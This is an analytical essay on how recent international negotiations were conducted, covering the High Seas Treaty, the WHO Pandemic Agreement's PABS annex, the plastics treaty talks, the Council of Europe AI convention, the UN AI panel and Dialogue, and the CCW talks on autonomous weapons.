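If 100 parties vote on a protected area, 67 must first agree that they have exhausted their efforts to reach consensus, and then 75 must support the area. A party can also exempt itself by objecting in writing on one of the few grounds the treaty lists.

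Delegates left the underlying dispute over principle until the end. Lucia Solano, Colombia's legal adviser, recalls that the 134 developing countries in the Group of 77 and the developed countries stopped trying to persuade each other. They listed both principles in the same article: the common heritage of humankind "which is set out in the Convention", and the freedom of marine research "together with other freedoms of the high seas". Delegates had a finished text about an hour after they agreed on this wording. Developed countries can say that the Convention applies common heritage only to the seabed. Solano says developing countries will maintain that it applies everywhere, and she expects a court to decide one day.

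Because of the rush, nobody outside the room saw the text until almost 24 hours after Lee closed the meeting. Nicaragua complained that small developing countries had found it difficult to take part, and Russia reserved the right to propose amendments once it had studied the text. Lee allowed lawyers and translators to edit the draft but not to change its substance. The conference adopted it by consensus on 19 June 2023, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision.

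It is hard to say how much of this success was due to Lee's methods. *The ship has reached the shore* (2023), an article about the final session, calls the outcome somewhat surprising and attributes it to a combination of influences. The voting rule probably discouraged states from refusing to compromise, but this is only an inference because they never voted. The stakes were also lower than they might appear. Few companies yet earned much from high-seas organisms, so governments were mostly dividing future income. The treaty also exempts warships, and its rules on genetic resources do not cover ordinary fishing.

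### What the high seas treaty left for later

The High Seas Treaty took effect on 17 January 2026 and reached 100 parties that September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). China and Japan have joined. The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* reports that the United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, so it can attend meetings but cannot vote.

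The parties will hold their first conference in January 2027. Negotiators left them many decisions, including how a company that profits from a high-seas organism should pay and who will monitor and enforce protected areas. At a preparatory meeting in 2026, governments could not agree on a way to nominate members of the treaty's expert bodies early, so those bodies will not be complete in January. Because one of them must review every proposal for a protected area, the parties cannot approve the first areas before their second conference.

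Although negotiators postponed the terms of payment, they agreed on an interim arrangement. On top of their yearly share of the treaty's budget, developed countries must pay half that amount into a special fund. The parties can replace this arrangement by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus. The chemical weapons negotiators had postponed inspections of ordinary factories in a similar way.

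However, the interim payment may last a long time. Developed countries might prefer it to a share of real profits, and with 100 parties voting, any 26 could keep it in place. The European Union can cast one vote for each member state that has joined the treaty, so it could do this alone if all 27 had joined. But the treaty still operates in the meantime, and states can propose protected areas without waiting for a deal on profits.

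### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Vaccine makers need samples of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, quickly. The country where an outbreak begins has them, but it may be too poor to buy the resulting vaccine. Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples in 2007 after learning that a foreign company had developed a vaccine from one of them. WHO members agreed in 2011 on a scheme that exchanges flu samples for a share of vaccines and other benefits. No such scheme existed for coronaviruses in 2020, and rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

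WHO members began negotiating a broader agreement in December 2021. Its central exchange is the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of germs that might cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, with at least half of that share donated and the rest available to WHO at affordable prices.

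Both sides could gain from this exchange, but the country with the outbreak has to go first. It shares samples in the first days, and the vaccines arrive months later, when it can no longer take back a published sequence. Developing countries therefore want binding contracts with everyone who uses the material. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries favour anonymous access to the sequences. If WHO does not know which companies downloaded a sequence, it cannot easily ask them for vaccines. Developed countries are presumably concerned that registration and contracts would slow research when speed matters most, and they are also home to most of the large vaccine companies.

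Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and the following spring they still disagreed about how PABS should work. They solved the immediate problem by putting the principle and the 20% target in the main text and leaving the contracts, laboratories and databases to an annex, which a new working group would write. The negotiators finished the main text in April 2025, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted it on 20 May. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries had supported it, none had opposed it and 11 had abstained. The United States had left the talks that January, when President Donald Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO.

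### An adopted agreement that nobody can sign

Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex. This condition protects developing countries, which might otherwise accept new duties to monitor and report outbreaks without ever receiving what they were promised in return. It keeps the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" in force after the main text has been adopted.

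The working group was supposed to finish the annex for the May 2026 World Health Assembly but could not, and asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The group met again in July and September. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates in September were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a dangerous germ, which laboratories and databases would take part, and even which germs the system would cover.

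He also found the mood calm. Some delegations told him there was no reason to rush when so much was at stake. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had said in July that the next pandemic would not wait. Both attitudes are understandable, but delegates in Geneva lose little from another month of talks, and nobody knows when the next outbreak will make the delay harmful.

WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that, after a further meeting in November, members promised to finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2027. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications. The high seas treaty also needed 60, and reached that number two years after it opened for signature. If the Pandemic Agreement takes as long, it will take effect around the middle of 2029, about four years after its adoption.

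Moving PABS to an annex has so far mainly shifted the deadlock to the annex negotiations. It did let governments settle the rest of the text and record the 20% target while they still had momentum from COVID-19. They might have lost both if they had kept arguing over everything at once. But delegates writing the annex face the same conflict with fewer subjects to trade. A country that gave way on surveillance in 2025, hoping for better terms on vaccines, can now withhold that concession only by refusing to ratify.

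The high seas negotiators postponed less than the pandemic negotiators and prepared better for failure. Their treaty includes an interim payment, whereas the Pandemic Agreement would have no legal force if a pandemic began tomorrow. WHO's constitution allows the Assembly to adopt agreements by a two-thirds vote, so developing countries might be able to pass an annex they like, but it would be of little use to them if the countries with the vaccine factories refused to join. A treaty that offered poorer states a later share in the benefits of AI would also have to make that promise believable.

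### Plastics: a mandate that both sides could accept

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which sets the UN's environmental policy, agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution. Its resolution called for a comprehensive approach to the "full life cycle" of plastic. According to the usual summary, given in EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*, this cycle includes production, design and disposal. But the resolution did not settle whether the treaty would limit global plastic production.

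About 100 countries want the treaty to address growing plastic production, arguing that waste collection will never catch up if output keeps rising. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers reject any limit on production, since plastic is made mostly from oil and gas, and want the treaty to deal with waste and reuse. The phrase "full life cycle" made it possible to start the talks in 2022 because each side could read it in its own way, and delegates have argued about its meaning ever since.

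The committee also started without agreed rules of procedure. Its draft rules allowed two-thirds of the members voting to decide a matter of substance as a last resort. At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and several others objected to this rule, and the argument took up about two of the five days. Delegates ended it with a statement that they disagreed about the rule and would recall the disagreement if anyone tried to use it. The committee has applied its draft rules provisionally ever since. In practice it works by consensus, like the parties to the climate and biodiversity conventions, who never agreed on a voting rule either.

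### More brackets, then two rejected drafts

The first complete draft of the plastics treaty, in September 2023, was about 30 pages long. Delegates added their own proposals at the next two sessions, and by the spring of 2024 the text had grown to more than 70 pages with about 3,700 brackets. At the session in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024, the committee's chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, replaced it with a much shorter text. His last version there had 22 pages and about 370 brackets. Busan was supposed to be the final session, but it ended without a treaty.

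When delegates met again in Geneva in August 2025, they wrote directly into the chair's text, and each side protected itself by bracketing the other's additions. After five days the text had 35 pages and almost 1,500 brackets. Rena Lee had avoided this kind of growth by keeping control of the draft between sessions and sending single paragraphs to small groups.

On 13 August, with a day left, Vayas issued a clean draft. It contained no limits on production, and dozens of countries immediately refused to work from it. Several oil-producing states also objected, for different reasons. Just after midnight on the final night, he issued another draft, which recognised current levels of production as unsustainable but still did not limit them and left about a hundred points open. The delegates did not accept this text either, and the session closed on the morning of 15 August. His text from Busan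 remained the formal basis for the talks.

Vayas had less to build on than the chairs who succeeded with this move. Adolf von Wagner, for example, only had to fill the gaps in a chemical weapons treaty that the major powers already wanted. The countries in Geneva had not agreed on the core of a treaty, so Vayas could only take a side on production or leave it out of the draft. Leaving it out also favored one side, because that was what the oil producers wanted.

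### A new chair and the same dispute

Vayas resigned that autumn. Interplas Insights' *INC elects new Chair of Plastics Treaty Negotiations* says that critics had often said his negotiations lacked transparency. On 7 February 2026 the committee elected Julio Cordano, a Chilean diplomat, as chair at a one-day session, according to Chemical Processing's *Countries Elect New Chair for Global Plastics Treaty Talks*. The committee did not discuss the treaty itself at that session.

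Cordano then held informal meetings of the heads of delegation, which had no power to take decisions. Before the first meeting, in Nairobi, he told The New Indian Express (*Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*) that he wanted delegates to restart their discussions and look for compromises. He still hoped for a treaty by consensus. Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* reported that some people who wanted a strong treaty said the organisers were excluding them. Lee had also shut observers out, but only after years of more open sessions.

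In August 2026 Cordano published an "aid to negotiations", a title Lee had also used for her paper of options. Packaging Insights' *UN Global Plastics Treaty* quotes a complaint from Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that the word "production" was now either in brackets or gone. Cordano answered that the text was up to the member states. After another meeting in Bangkok, he still thought a deal was possible in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

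He has since added an article on the treaty's scope, which delegates were due to discuss in December. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that the article includes wording delegates could use to exclude either all production of new plastic or only the amount produced. Youngman said it "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". America's Plastic Makers, an industry group, called the paper a positive procedural step. The committee meets formally again in Nairobi in March.

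### How much of the plastics deadlock is procedural?

A firm voting rule would not guarantee the 100 countries their limits. They would win a two-thirds vote only if no more than 50 countries voted against them. Roughly 180 countries took part in Geneva, so of the remaining 80, at least 30 would have to abstain or at least 20 would have to vote with them. Even if the 100 countries won, the largest producers could stay out of the treaty and go on making plastic, though members could refuse to buy some of it.

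The missing voting rule still matters because it changes what each side loses by waiting. In the high seas talks, a state that refused to compromise risked a treaty written by two-thirds of the others. In the plastics talks, which rely on consensus, a state that opposes production limits can refuse every draft and go on producing as much plastic as it likes. Supporters of limits can also block a weak treaty, and the European Union has said it cannot accept one that deals only with waste.

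The underlying conflict over plastic production looks like the larger obstacle. Since Geneva the committee has changed its chair, its style of meeting and its working paper, but the two sides are still about as far apart on production as before. The high seas negotiators disagreed over money, but they could settle that with a modest payment. Oil-producing countries expect plastic to provide a growing share of their income, and nobody has offered them anything in exchange for giving that up.

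Negotiators could postpone the question again by adopting a treaty on waste and products and letting a later conference of the parties decide on production. Supporters of limits might accept this if that conference could vote, as it can under the high seas treaty, but governments also disagree about voting. This option also depends on Cordano's article on scope, because if delegates use its wording to exclude production, the parties would have to amend the treaty before they could take up limits.

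## The first negotiated texts on AI: the Council of Europe convention and the UN's AI bodies

Governments have already used these methods to negotiate on AI. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted the first binding treaty on AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither agreement limits the development of advanced AI, and governments reached both partly by asking little of the states that were hardest to persuade.

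### Who negotiated the Strasbourg treaty

Experts working for the Council of Europe studied the idea of a treaty from 2019 to 2021. Its governing body, the Committee of Ministers, then told a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to write one, and the committee started work in 2022, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The committee's mandate, which the Council of Europe (2024) quotes in its explanatory report on the finished treaty, was to write a framework convention that would protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, be "conducive to innovation", and consist mainly of general principles.

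The ministers opened the talks to the European Union and to outside states that shared the organisation's values. Eleven such states joined, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. China was absent, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022. The negotiators therefore had less to disagree about than negotiators of a global treaty would.

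The outside states had no vote, so they could not formally block a consensus, but they could refuse to sign. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* points out that the treaty would have less power and reach without the United States, Canada and Japan. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the members had good reason to look for wording that the United States would accept.

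### Why the drafting moved behind closed doors

In June 2022, Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the committee, supplied a complete first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022). In September the committee handed the drafting to a group that only potential parties to the treaty could attend, though civil society and companies could still speak in the plenary.

The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes Euractiv's explanation that the Americans wanted "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". The site's anonymous sources also said that the committee had never formally taken the decision and that the secretariat had written it into the minutes under American pressure. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) says that the committee did take the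 decision.

In January 2023 several excluded groups asked to join the drafting sessions, or at least to watch them. Four member states supported closer observation, but the committee upheld the earlier decision. Schneider offered a compromise in which the plenary would meet before and after every drafting session, and everyone would receive the new wording and the reasons for it within days.

The critics were not satisfied. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), written by members of one of the excluded groups, noted that the organisation had let observers stay in the negotiations when it modernised its privacy convention. Closed drafting is common in treaty talks, though, because a government can more easily give up a position that it never took in public. Many governments were shut out when a small group wrote the Copenhagen Accord, but none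 were in Strasbourg. The people excluded there were those most likely to object if the draft became weaker, which it did. The drafting also did not stay secret. By June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* was describing American pressure to water down the treaty.

### How the drafts changed

The European Union slowed the talks because it wanted to finish its own AI Act first. According to Statewatch, the European Commission wrote to EU countries in August 2022 telling them to hold back, and received authority to negotiate for the Union that November. The committee had planned to finish in 2023 but finished in March 2024.

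Schneider's zero draft and the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) both applied the same rules to governments and companies. After delegates had read through the revised draft once, Schneider produced the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He put an asterisk beside each article that contained his own proposals, which the committee had not yet discussed. In the table of contents, 21 of the 34 articles have one. The document was therefore mostly a chair's text, but its preamble was still a rolling text full of brackets and rival options. The article on scope no longer mentioned public or private actors.

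Negotiators still disagreed about how the treaty should apply to private companies. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), issued that December for the final reading, gave three options. Option A covered public authorities and companies alike. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and asked states to take "appropriate steps" about companies. Option C covered both but let states deal with companies gradually. The draft also included four versions of a national security exemption. CADE reports that the United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, wanted to leave private companies out. The final treaty is closest to Option B.

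| Subject | Zero draft, June 2022 | Working draft, July 2023 | Final treaty, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same rules as for public bodies | Not mentioned separately | Each state chooses how to deal with them |
| National security | Only defence excluded, but states could restrict some individual rights on security grounds | Exceptions to the main principles only where existing law allowed them | States need not apply the treaty |
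| Research | Covered | Exempt, unless testing or use could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Exempt until the system is available for use, with a similar exception for testing |
| Bans | A list of banned uses, including some social scoring | States had to create a way to ban certain uses | States must assess whether they need bans |

### What the treaty requires

Suppose a city in a country that has joined the treaty uses an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit. Under Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), each party "shall apply" the convention to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. The country must therefore have measures on privacy, discrimination, transparency and risk, and if the system violates someone's human rights, that person must be able to complain to an authority. The country may already meet these duties,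 because most require a state only to "adopt or maintain" measures. The explanatory report confirms that existing laws can be enough and that the treaty creates no new human rights.

Now suppose that a bank uses a similar system to decide who gets a loan. The country must "address risks and impacts" from such private uses, either by applying the treaty's main obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary according to the explanatory report. Each party has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the obligations in full, the European Union said it would do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. A party can amend its declaration at any time to tighten or loosen its approach to companies.

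A country does not have to apply the treaty when an intelligence agency uses an AI system to protect national security, on the understanding that the agency will follow international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The exemption also applies when a private contractor does the work. The treaty still covers ordinary policing and the civilian uses of systems that also serve national security. It excludes national defence entirely, in wording that the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

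The exemption for research has had less attention, but it would matter a lot for advanced AI. A company that has trained a very capable model but not yet made it available for use is mostly outside the treaty, unless its tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The treaty forbids reservations, except one for federal states that divide powers between central and regional governments. But a state that objects to regulating companies does not need a reservation, because the text already gives it a choice that has much the same effect.

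### Did the treaty trade strength for participation?

Critics had asked for the opposite result. ARTICLE 19's open letter *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* called on negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. After the text was final, Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argued that its lack of clarity was especially risky because private companies do so much of the development and deployment of AI. Even the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had wanted companies covered. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Assembly urged member states to apply the treaty fully to them anyway.

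The convention's defenders answered that states with different legal systems needed flexibility and that the text would become stronger as it was used. The explanatory report says the drafters expect states that do not apply the full obligations to companies to develop their approaches over time. The Assembly hoped the treaty's supervisory body would bring advances by interpreting the treaty dynamically. When the convention opened for signature in September 2024, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, called it "a strong and balanced text", Irish Tech News reported.

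Gradual improvement of the convention would depend mainly on what each state decides for itself, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. A conference of the parties supervises the convention and can make recommendations. Parties settle disputes through negotiation or another peaceful method that both sides choose, so a reluctant state would face little pressure beyond criticism.

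The concessions brought signatures. CADE names four countries that wanted companies left out, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, and all four have signed. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). But only five of the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that took part have signed. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in late October the Dutch database still listed no other ratification.

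The treaty is therefore not in force. It will take effect a little over three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. Ratification by the European Union would count towards the five but not the three. China could join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

So far the critics have the stronger argument about what the members received in return. Like the Arms Trade Treaty, the text contains concessions to governments that may never ratify it. But a strict treaty without the United States might have added little for EU countries, which already had the AI Act, and Norway still chose the stronger option under the flexible text. The flexibility mainly disadvantages people in countries that would have accepted strict rules for companies but can now join without them.

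### Five drafts of a UN resolution

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that included decisions to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue. The Assembly left the details to later talks. That November its president asked two ambassadors, Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica, to lead those talks, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

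Co-facilitators like these do much the same work as a conference chair. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* dates their paper of possible elements to 28 February 2025 and their zero draft to 19 March. Three revisions followed in May and June, and a fourth on 17 July.

One change made it clearer that the two bodies were not to discuss military AI. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned "the non-military domain" only when describing the earlier Compact. By the fourth revision, the draft explicitly limited the resolution, the panel and the Dialogue to that domain. Presumably, some governments had found the earlier wording too easy to interpret as allowing military topics.

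Another change reduced what the talks might lead to. In the third revision, published by the United Nations (2025), new co-facilitators would have led consultations on a further resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before governments reviewed the Compact. The final text calls only for consultations on common understandings about priorities. Neither outcome would be binding, but a General Assembly resolution would have required governments to agree on its wording line by line.

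Facilitators often test a nearly finished text with a silence procedure. They send it to every government with a deadline, and if nobody objects in writing by then, the text counts as agreed. Suppose they send a draft at noon on Monday and allow 72 hours. A government that writes on Wednesday to reject one paragraph has "broken silence", and the facilitators usually have to revise the draft and try again. If no government objects by noon on Thursday, they can put the text forward for adoption.

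The test is the same as for consensus in a meeting, but delegates have time to consult their capitals, and no chair can declare a decision adopted before they speak. A government may still stay silent only because a ministry did not answer in time. It can also stay silent and then ask for a vote when the Assembly meets.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The member states had agreed to, or at least did not object to, a way of studying and discussing how to govern AI. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) overstates this by saying that all 193 had reached consensus on how to govern it.

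### The panel and the first Dialogue

The agreement did not extend to appointing the panel, which the Assembly put to a vote in February 2026. It approved a list of 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Under a consensus rule, either could have stopped the panel from starting work. The Assembly could appoint scientists without American cooperation, but it would need a great deal of cooperation to limit what American companies build.

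The experts serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They can brief the Assembly up to twice a year, and are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Their work could still help later negotiators, much as the MIT model of seabed mining may have helped Tommy Koh's group.

Governments held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. The Dialogue lets governments and others exchange views and experience on AI governance. It had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, a resolution or any other agreed text. Instead, its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. Delegates do not have to approve the summary, so none of them can block it, but it does not commit them to anything. Governments would have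 to agree on a new mandate before using the Dialogue to write the global framework on AI risks that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for in November 2026.

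## Autonomous weapons: a rolling text from 2024 to 2026

Governments left national defence out of the Council of Europe's AI treaty and military AI out of the UN's new AI bodies. They discuss autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving the strike, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 experts from its member states agreed on a list of elements for an agreement on these weapons. In November the members gave themselves two years to write the agreement, but they did not decide whether it would be binding.

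### The Convention and its mandate

The Convention dates from 1980. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, decide by consensus. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions left this forum to write their own treaty, as the landmine group had done in 1996. The parties have adopted no new law restricting weapons in the past 30 years, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* ("Killer robots are already here"), relaying The Guardian's reporting.

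The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts that any party can join. *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 9* (Acheson, 2021) describes how the group worked for months on an ambitious draft report in 2021, then failed to agree on any recommendations. In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

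Diplomats use "instrument" for almost any formal document, from a treaty to a political declaration. The mandate left open which kind the text would become, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could work on it together. Austria took part to get a binding protocol, and Turkey also took part, while maintaining that the work should not even be a step towards one.

### Five boxes

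Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group and had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In August 2024 he gave delegates a rolling text compiled from their proposals. He divided it into boxes, one for each subject, so that delegates could discuss and revise them separately. The version dated 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), had five boxes.

| Box | Subject | Example from the December 2025 version |
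|---|---|---|
| I | Which weapons the text covers | A weapon can count as lethal even if it is used only to damage objects |
| II | Existing law | The law of war binds states and people, not machines |
| III | Prohibitions and human control | Nobody may use a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires |
| IV | Precautions during a weapon's life | States should carry out legal reviews and realistic tests |
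| V | Responsibility | States must make sure that individuals can be held to account |

Nearly all of this version was free of brackets, but a note at the top made every box provisional until the group had agreed on all of them.

### How the definition changed

Box I was the hardest to settle, because a government that dislikes a rule can also escape it through a narrow definition. The first version, in August 2024, included weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation", so it might have covered a drone whose operator only presses a button to confirm each target. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists new versions on 27, 28 and 30 August. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, reports that in den Bosch wrote the last of these after private consultations with a few states and presented it with about an hour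 left. The other delegates were unhappy, and the session ended without agreement on the wording.

He revised the box again in March and May 2025, and on 3 and 4 September during the group's next session. On 5 September delegates also discussed wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). By December the text no longer included the phrase about nominal input and described a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A sentence below it added that a weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets.

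In 2026 this passage became paragraph 25 of the group's draft report, and delegates argued over an exception for attacks on a target, or a "specific group of targets", that a person had already chosen. Some governments wanted to be sure that the definition left out "fire-and-forget" missiles, which armies have used for decades. An officer who sees four tanks beside a bridge, for example, can launch a missile that homes in on them. Most delegates agreed that the definition should cover a drone sent to patrol a valley and attack any tank it detects. The exception would not apply to that drone, because no person chose the tanks beforehand.

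The order of those words mattered. Bangladesh pointed out that "a specific group of targets" might mean a category, such as all the tanks in the valley, from which the weapon then picks. It preferred "a group of specific targets", meaning that a person has picked each one. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the final session, records a different worry from Brazil and Ireland, that the officer's decision could be out of date by the time the missile arrives. If the missile takes an hour, the tanks may have moved next to a hospital.

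In den Bosch kept his word order and addressed the ambiguity on the last day by reading out an understanding for the record, which the United Nations transcribed. A "specific group" meant targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chose targets from a category was covered by the definition. He added that the definition depended on what a system could do, whatever its designers had intended. This let him meet part of Bangladesh's concern without reopening a sentence that others had accepted. But a spoken understanding is weaker than treaty wording, and later negotiators may not feel bound by it.

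Delegations also disagreed over the word "lethal". South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the definition. Panama and Ireland objected, and Panama's delegate noted that the law of war also protects civilians from injury and protects their property. The compromise kept "lethal" in the weapons' name and stated that using a weapon without killing anyone does not exclude it from the definition.

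### "Shall", "should" and "must"

Leaving the legal form open made the talks easier to start but the text harder to draft. Under the December text, states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch deleted the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it was treaty language. He could not replace it with "should", since that might weaken duties that states already had. The delegates had not decided what kind of document they were writing, so he could find no verb for the rule and left it for possible future negotiations.

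Elsewhere the group used "must", which Turkey accepted on the understanding that the word only described obligations each state already had. This worked for existing law, but it could not create the new rule that supporters of a treaty wanted.

The wording on human control also weakened. The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but in the final days delegates referred instead to "control and human judgment". Turkey stated for the record that this did not require a person to control a weapon directly at every moment.

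In den Bosch treated the paragraphs on prohibitions and human control as a package and took them to an informal evening meeting. The next day he stopped the clock, a conference custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline as if the deadline had not yet arrived. The group adopted its report by consensus early on Saturday, though the formal date of adoption was Friday 4 September.

Agreement required considerable concessions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon was predictable and reliable. It referred only to the law of war, whereas earlier drafts had covered international law in general. Austria complained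 that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Still, states that had disagreed for more than a decade now had a common definition, and the American delegation called it one of the group's main achievements.

### From 42 states to 76

While in den Bosch was shortening the text, more governments were saying it was good enough to negotiate on. Brazil first said so in September 2025 on behalf of 42 states, 39 of them parties to the Convention. Four more joined that November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that the number passed 70 during one week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. By September it was 76, including 70 of the 128 parties.

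Campaigners presented this as support for a binding treaty, but the original supporters had promised slightly less. The version of the statement that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted as a working paper calls the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument", without saying that the instrument must be binding. France and Germany signed it, yet Antena 3 lists them among the countries that argued for a non-binding agreement in November 2026. France in fact wanted a mixture of binding and voluntary measures, and Switzerland had said it was open to one. The vague word "instrument", which had brought Turkey into the talks, had also helped to enlarge the majority.

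In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Nine states, including China, abstained.

### Five days in November

The parties hold a Review Conference every five years. The seventh, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. The ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within a year. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026).

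Russia's delegation had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to control its own weapons. On the first morning of the conference, it objected to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, taking part in the debate. The conference could not adopt an agenda without consensus on this point, so its president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, had to send delegates into private consultations for much of the week. On Thursday Russia asked for changes to the draft report, some in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, as Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes.

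A deadline usually pushes negotiators to compromise, but only if they want a result. Time spent on the agenda hurt Brazil and Austria more than it hurt Russia, which could accept the existing law. The procedural disputes also left no time to review how well parties were obeying the Convention's existing protocols.

On Friday evening some delegates gathered around Russia's representative, and fifteen delegates later talked quietly on a staircase. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that a draft from that night, which AFP saw, would have started negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly have set out how the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and could have added further rules where appropriate.

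One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, answered that "nobody's innocent" and hinted that other countries were behind Russia. Both may have been right, because under consensus a government that shares an objection can stay quiet and let another take the blame. The United States had voted against negotiations a month earlier, though diplomats told The Guardian that its delegates, unlike Russia's, had looked for a compromise in Geneva.

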